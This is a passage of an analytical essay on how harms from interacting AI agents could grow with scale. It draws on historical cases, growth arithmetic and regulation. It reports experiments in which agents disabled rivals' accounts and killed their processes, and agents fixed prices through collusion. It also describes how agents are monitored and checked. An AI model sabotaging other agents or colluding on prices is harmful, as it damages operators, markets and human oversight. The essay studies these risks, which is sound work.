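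When the only names were Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in their first game, and 50.8 per cent chose M. By the third game, 56.3 per cent did. The shift came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. A tester could find this bias in a single agent by giving it an invented history, but would have to know which histories a group produces.

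Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one name and introduced agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. The lowest figure came from a group of 48, so one such agent was enough. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

Moltbook was roughly a thousand times as large as the groups of 24. The tipping-point tests used one group size for each model, so they do not show whether changing a convention among 10,000 agents would take 200 stubborn agents or only a few. The game also used meaningless letters, random meetings and copies of a single model. Agents with real tasks may have stronger reasons to resist or follow a new convention.

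### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways that groups of AI agents can fail. Agents may fail to cooperate even though they share a goal, fight because their goals differ, or cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic's experiments provide small examples of all three. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group may acquire dangerous abilities or goals that no member has alone.

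In a test of miscoordination, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each agent had a sensible reason to ask often, but together they flooded the system with automatic requests, so any single request was very unlikely to succeed. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

To create a conflict, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing their rivals' processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled.

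A pricing game with three to eight sellers tested collusion. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. Each of these settings was built to bring out a particular problem, and the conflict and pricing games had only a handful of agents. The results show that current agents can behave in these ways, but not how often they would in a real market with thousands of sellers.

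### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had large numbers of interacting programs long before language models. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official report, by staff of the two American market regulators, traced the fall to one large sale of E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

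An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

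The two kinds of program could each cause the other to trade more. If each contract the selling program sells changes hands m times in the next minute, those trades prompt it to sell another 0.09 × m contracts. At m = 5 that is 0.45, and the effect dies out. When m is above about 11, it exceeds 1, and the selling grows until the firm has nothing left to sell. The program treated high volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, but much of the volume was the same contracts being resold.

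Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business doubted the official account. The exchange where the contracts trade objected that the sale made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of volume while it was under way, in a market that was already falling. These small shares make it hard to blame the selling program alone, though the sale could still have had a large effect if other programs amplified it.

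Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the crash of 6 May with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. A test of these traders' programs on an ordinary day would therefore have shown much the same behaviour, with no crash. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. About 250 firms traded the contract during that hour, so the disruption did not require an enormous number of participants.

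### Copies that fail together

People often deal with unreliable judgements by collecting several and taking the majority view. If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they are copies that make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, just like one agent. For averages, the number of independent agents that N correlated ones are worth is

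effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1) × c)

where c is the correlation between the errors of any two agents. If c is 0.3, a thousand agents are worth 3.3 independent ones, and a million are worth no more. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces a thousand to 91.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model can behave very similarly. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another test, where each agent could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents could talk to one another but still duplicated their work. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different instructions, histories and underlying models.

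Correlated errors and spreading errors need different remedies. Cutting the links between agents stops an error from spreading, but it does not prevent a thousand copies of a model from each making the same mistake independently. Using several different models helps with both problems, provided the models do not share the fault.

### Keeping R below 1

The case for confidence is that people control most of the things that determine R. In a simple model,

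R = contacts × chance of passing an error on × share of agents that would accept it × share of errors that checks miss

An agent with ten contacts and a 20 per cent chance of passing an error to each will pass it to two of them on average, so R is 2. If half the agents run models that would reject the error, R falls to 1. Adding a check that catches 40 per cent of errors lowers it further, to 0.6. Xie and colleagues built such a check, which compares each claim in a message with a record of confirmed claims. In at least 89 per cent of runs, it prevented the planted error from surviving to the end.

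Those controls have to improve as contact grows. If each agent has a hundred contacts instead of ten and nothing else changes, R is 6, and the check would have to catch more than 90 per cent of errors to bring it below 1. Limiting contact also has a drawback, because agents correct one another. In an example from Niu and colleagues, each agent's own evidence is right 65 per cent of the time, and it needs to hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. If agents accept two-thirds of the false claims they see, 16 contacts already give an R of 1.28. The majority-vote calculation assumes independent evidence, so copies of one model would need more contacts or might never reach 90 per cent.

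Human checks are the hardest to scale. Martin's 1,000 agents did nearly 29,000 hours of work in just over a day, far more than a person could read. Anthropic instead kept each agent in a separate environment without internet access, and used one program to check every command before it ran and another to review the agents' actions. The task also had an unusually strict check in the proof language Lean. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, whichever agent wrote it, so a false lemma could not spread through the team as a proved result. But Lean did not check the notes and plans the agents left for one another, and most work that companies might give to a thousand agents has no equivalent of Lean.

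## How to judge whether an invisible effect deserves attention now

Analysts cannot study every harm that might appear at a thousand times the present scale, but the six historical cases can help them decide what to check first. In the table, the time to visible harm starts when large-scale use begins, and persistence is how long the cause would remain after people stopped adding to it.

| Case and year of warning | Mechanism understood | Growth foreseen | What the analysis missed | Time to visible harm | Persistence |
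|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1896 | mostly | no, far too slow | how little the sea absorbs | over a century | centuries |
| Antibiotic resistance, 1945 | partly | yes | genes passing between bacteria | a few years | slow to fade |
| CFCs, 1974 | yes | yes | reactions on polar clouds | about 50 years | decades to a century |
| Space debris, 1978 | yes | somewhat too fast | other sources of small debris | about 50 years | months to centuries |
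| Supersonic airliners, 1971 | mostly | no, nobody built the fleet | reactions that control hydroxyl | none seen | a few years |
| Aerosol cooling, 1971 | partly | no, far too fast | natural haze, response of clouds | none seen | about a week |

In every case the analysts understood at least part of the mechanism. Most of the large errors came from the assumed growth or from a process they had left out. Some omissions led them to underestimate the danger, as with the polar clouds, and others led them to overestimate it. The two harms that never occurred would also have been the quickest to undo. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but waiting would have done less harm in those two than in the others.

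### Seven questions

1. Can researchers test each step of the mechanism separately? For CFCs they could, using balloons for one step and laboratory measurements for another. If nobody can name a step to test, the first job is to look for a mechanism.
2. Which pattern of growth applies? Doubling the activity may double the harm, quadruple it, or push the system past a threshold.
3. How far away is the threshold? The useful answer is a factor, such as "a hundred times today's level". For a harm with no true threshold, the analyst can use the level at which it becomes serious.
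4. Where would the signal show first? Carbon dioxide left a fingerprint in the upper stratosphere long before it measurably warmed the ground.
5. What has the analysis left out? It helps to search separately for processes that would make the harm worse and processes that would offset it, because people tend to look harder for one kind.
6. How long would research and a response take?
7. How long would the harm persist after the response?

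A "no" to the first question does not settle whether the effect deserves attention now, but it means that the answers to the second and third are guesses, as is any date calculated from them.

### The timing rule

If an activity grows by the same factor every year,

years to threshold = log(factor remaining)/log(yearly growth factor)

The table gives the result for several growth rates. The 13.5 per cent is the average growth in CFC output between 1945 and 1974.

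| Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78 | 234 |
| 13.5% | 18 | 55 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| fourfold | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| fivefold | 1.4 | 4.3 |

How soon a harm becomes visible depends on how it scales with the activity that causes it. If the harm grows with the square of the activity, a thousandfold increase in harm takes only a 32-fold increase in activity. When activity grows at a constant percentage rate, that takes half as long as it would if harm grew in proportion to activity.

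Attention is due once

research time + response time + lag before the harm is visible ≈ years to threshold

The lag matters because people usually don't respond fully until they can see damage, and by then more of it is on the way. By the same rule, if research, response and lag together take T years and the activity grows by a factor of g each year, work should begin when the activity is at 1/g^T of the threshold. About 22 years passed between the warning about CFCs and the end of production in industrial countries. At 13.5 per cent annual growth, a delay that long means starting at a sixteenth of the threshold. If the activity grows fivefold each year, even a five-year delay means starting at about a three-thousandth of the threshold, when there may be nothing to see.

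Fast growth also changes which errors matter. If the analyst puts the threshold ten times too high, the predicted date of crossing it is 78 years late at 3 per cent annual growth but only 1.4 years late at fivefold annual growth. For a fast-growing activity, finding out how long a response would take is therefore more useful than locating the threshold precisely.

The weak point is the assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. Part of that growth came from training runs, which have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that developers should reach around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold, and a thousandfold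 increase takes 5.4 years instead of 4.3. The leading companies have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. If that share stops rising, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years.

Growth can also come in jumps. According to Lewis, the number of active satellites in low orbit rose by nearly 12,000 in the five years to July 2026. In 2026 alone, American regulators received applications for more than 1.2 million. A trend line fitted to past launches would be little help in predicting what happens if regulators approve those applications.

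### An example: errors that spread between AI agents

Errors that spread between AI agents are a good test of the questions because the harm is mostly invisible today. Researchers can separately measure the rates of contact, transmission and correction that determine the reproduction number R, and the threshold for sustained spread is R = 1.

The distance to the threshold depends on the chance that an error is passed on at each contact. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand, after allowing for corrections. R then reaches 1 when each agent has a thousand contacts. If a typical agent has ten, contacts per agent must grow 100-fold to reach the threshold. Nobody publishes the growth in contacts between agents, so I use the growth in chip sales as a rough substitute. At 2.5-fold a year, 100-fold growth takes five years. At the sixfold rate that Epoch AI reports for 2023, it would take 2.6 years.

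The substitute could be wrong in either direction. Models that need less compute would let the same chips run more agents, while a company that limits each agent to ten contacts can run a million agents without raising R. A company can also cover the whole factor of 100 in a day by connecting its agents to a shared database, as Anthropic did with the thousand agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The five years therefore apply to agents in general, and some teams may already be near the threshold.

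The effect should first appear as longer chains of agents repeating an error. Researchers could plant a harmless marked sentence and count how many agents repeat it. They could also look at the best-connected agents separately, since an average can hide a group with R above 1. This test would miss mistakes that copies of one model share without any contact, as well as errors that change as agents reword them.

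Response times range from hours, for a company cutting the links between its own agents, to years, for rules that cover many companies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers took effect on 2 August 2026. An activity that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 130-fold in that time, slightly more than the factor remaining in the example. Effects within one company probably don't last long, because the company can restart its agents and clear their memories. Effects of text that agents have posted on public sites could last much longer, because other agents may read it and developers may train later models on it.

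On these numbers, the chance of transmission is worth measuring now. By the rule of three, if about 3,000 contacts produced no transmissions, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the chance per contact is below one in a thousand. The experiment is small, though they would have to repeat it for each model and each kind of error. The numbers do not justify a general limit on how many agents companies may connect, because the one-in-a-thousand chance is an assumption and better checks may keep R low.

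### Early-warning signals before a tipping point

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching threshold without knowing the mechanism. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. In a simple model with recovery rate r and disturbances of size σ,

variance = σ²/(2r)
correlation between readings one time step apart = e^(−r)

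If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer who sees both rising might conclude that a fishery or a lake is close to collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested how often it would be wrong to conclude from rising variance that a system is approaching collapse. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse, then ran each model 500 times to check how well rising variance distinguished the two.

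| Record | Collapses caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 readings | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank, 16 readings | 5% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice core, 121 readings | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that sounds for 5 per cent of stable systems and 5 per cent of collapsing ones does not help tell them apart. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated systems behaved as the theory assumes. A comparison of how well the two models fit the data worked better. It caught 61, 34 and 100 per cent of collapses at the same rate of false alarms.

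Even with the best result for variance, most alarms would be false if collapses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are approaching collapse. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of them but also sounds for 49 per cent of the others would sound for 45 of the 50 and about 466 of the other 950, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct.

Warning signals performed no better in a recent field test. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures from ten beehives in northern Italy, five that were heavily infested with mites and collapsed and five that survived. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5. Rising variance scored 0.32 on daily readings and 0.53 on readings every 20 minutes. A fall in average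 temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66 respectively. In their simulations, the standard signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, but infested colonies can collapse within a year or two.

Proverbio and colleagues find signs of slowing down, so the theory may well be right about bees, but healthy hives show similar trends. Data from ten hives also cannot show how well the signals work elsewhere.

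Reports of past successes need the same caution as famous warnings. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that variance and correlation tend to rise before a system collapses by chance, even when nothing about the system was changing. A researcher who studies only collapses will therefore find apparent warning signs in collapses that happened by chance.

Rapid growth makes the method even harder to use. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments with a heater that can set off loud, self-sustaining sound. The faster the experimenters approached the threshold, the less warning they had, with the warning time shrinking as a power of the speed. Also, many harms in the first section's list, such as a rare event with very many trials, involve no slowing down. For AI agents, the average chain of errors does lengthen as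 R approaches 1, and the mechanism explains why.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that societies struggle to control technology at any stage. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. If this were always true, the seven questions would be little use, because their answers would come too late.

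Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds it real but often manageable. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine emits known gases, so regulators can estimate its pollution before millions of people drive it. The slow and bitter disputes, such as those over smog, acid rain and CFCs, were mostly about newly discovered mechanisms. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better sign of trouble than a new technology.

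Parson acknowledges that climate change fits this argument poorly, because control was slow even though the mechanism had been known for a century. Knowing the mechanism evidently helps less when a large part of the economy depends on the cause. Parson also counts delayed control as a success only where the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapses or irreversible damage. That condition excludes some of the harms for which early attention matters most.

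Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite it often neglect them. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For AI agents, this would favour systems whose links an operator can cut without stopping all the work. People would still need to look for harm, but the response time in the timing rule would be shorter, so they could wait longer for evidence.

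### Scoring early actions

AI Impacts' survey of early actions took a different approach. Instead of asking whether a warning was sound, AI Impacts scored each action by how closely it resembled work on a distant and unfamiliar danger. The seven criteria and their weights were:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 |
| Lack of feedback while working on a solution | 10 |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 |
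| Novelty | 3 |
| Severity | 2 |
| Lack of concern among other scientists | 2 |
| Solution specific to the threat | 2 |

The physicist Leo Szilard's efforts, which the group used as a benchmark, scored 7.24 out of 10. Antibiotic resistance came next with 7.11, and the average was 5.6.

The scores do not measure whether a warning was right. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that wrongly predicted mass famines, scored 5.99, while Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored 3.74. Patterson was right, but he was responding to pollution that already existed. A funder who used these scores to choose warnings would favour distant and complicated predictions over well-supported ones.

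The scores also depend heavily on when a harm is taken to begin. AI Impacts put Fleming's warning more than 20 years ahead of the first resistant bacteria, but Stewart, in the group's later study, dates the first resistant infections to 1942, three years before his warning. On the survey's scale, a warning 20 years in advance earns 9.6 points and one with no lead time earns 2.75. Because lead time has a weight of 20 out of 44, that correction would cut the antibiotic score from about 7.1 to 4.0, near the bottom of the list. Stewart would still credit Fleming with about 20 years of lead time, measured to the late 1960s, when resistance became urgent.

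The most useful criterion is whether people can get feedback on the effect. On average the cases scored only 3.8 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7, because people nearly always had some experience to learn from. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common enough that work on AI will have it too, or that AI may be unusual in lacking it. The answer probably differs between harms. OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made its model sycophantic, but running six agents provides little feedback about what ten thousand would do.

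### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators have handled the uncertainty about large models by setting thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so these thresholds can apply before anyone has seen a harm or even a dangerous ability.

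Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly at current growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to MLex, the news service that published the report, France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk.

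Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead. The retraining experiments described earlier showed that the compute needed for a given ability fell about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set in 2023 to catch models with a particular ability would have to fall to about a fifth of its original level within two and a half years. The experiments used small models, so the rate for large ones may differ. But raising the threshold to regulate fewer companies would exempt more models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023.

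Training compute also doesn't measure how often people use a model or how many copies interact. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and may consider its number of users when it does. But it still judges models one at a time, much as regulators do with satellites.

Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. When tests show that a model has reached one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold back the release. These thresholds are more directly related to harm than a count of operations is, but they depend on tests that can miss an ability. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the next model may also pass a threshold by a wide margin. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached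 the relevant threshold. Requiring evidence of safety in this way gives earlier protection but causes more false alarms.

A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, but lets them decide most of the content.

### False alarms and delay

Whether a false alarm is worse than a delay depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Suppose a suspected harm has a 5 per cent chance of being real. It would cost 10,000 units, and a restriction costing 1,000 would prevent it. Restricting at once has an expected benefit of 5% × 10,000 = 500, half its cost. Now suppose a study costing 1 unit would show for certain whether the harm is real. If it is, the restriction saves a net 9,000, so the study is worth

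5% × 9,000 − 1 = 449

The study is an excellent investment even though the restriction, on present evidence, is a bad one.

Real studies make mistakes. If this one catches 90 per cent of real harms and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of the others, and each alarm leads to the restriction, its value falls to

(5% × 90% × 9,000) − (95% × 10% × 1,000) − 1 = 309

The lowest false-alarm rate that rising variance achieved at that level of detection was 49 per cent, which gives a value of about −60. Ignoring such a signal would be better than imposing the restriction every time it appears, but the signal could still help people decide where to look more closely. Proverbio and colleagues make the same point about beekeeping, where even an unreliable alert could be worthwhile if it came a month early and led to cheap preventive action.

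The usual standards of evidence do not reflect this difference. Scientists commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and pay less attention to the chance of missing a real effect. Boettiger and Hastings warn that scientists who do this risk missing a catastrophe in order to avoid a false alarm. This is a poor rule for deciding whether to measure something, though it may be reasonable for deciding whether to ban a product.

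Measuring an effect helps only if the study finishes in time and somebody uses the results. If an activity grows fivefold each year, it will be 125 times larger by the end of a three-year study. Stewart describes how the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested restricted antibiotic use in a hospital in the early years of penicillin, and hardly anyone noticed. Schummer reports that debates over the stratosphere helped lead to the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which was meant to examine new technologies routinely. Parson judges that such assessments have rarely guided decisions about risk in advance.

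When a study cannot finish in time, Parson recommends accepting some controls on weaker evidence, provided that regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn more. The 1978 change to bacon curing was a cheap control of this kind, and manufacturers could have stopped adding vitamin C if the concern had proved groundless. The 1976 swine flu campaign was much harder to reverse, because nobody can undo a vaccination. A temporary cap on contacts between agents would be more like the bacon rule, as long as companies had not yet built products that need more contacts than the cap allows.
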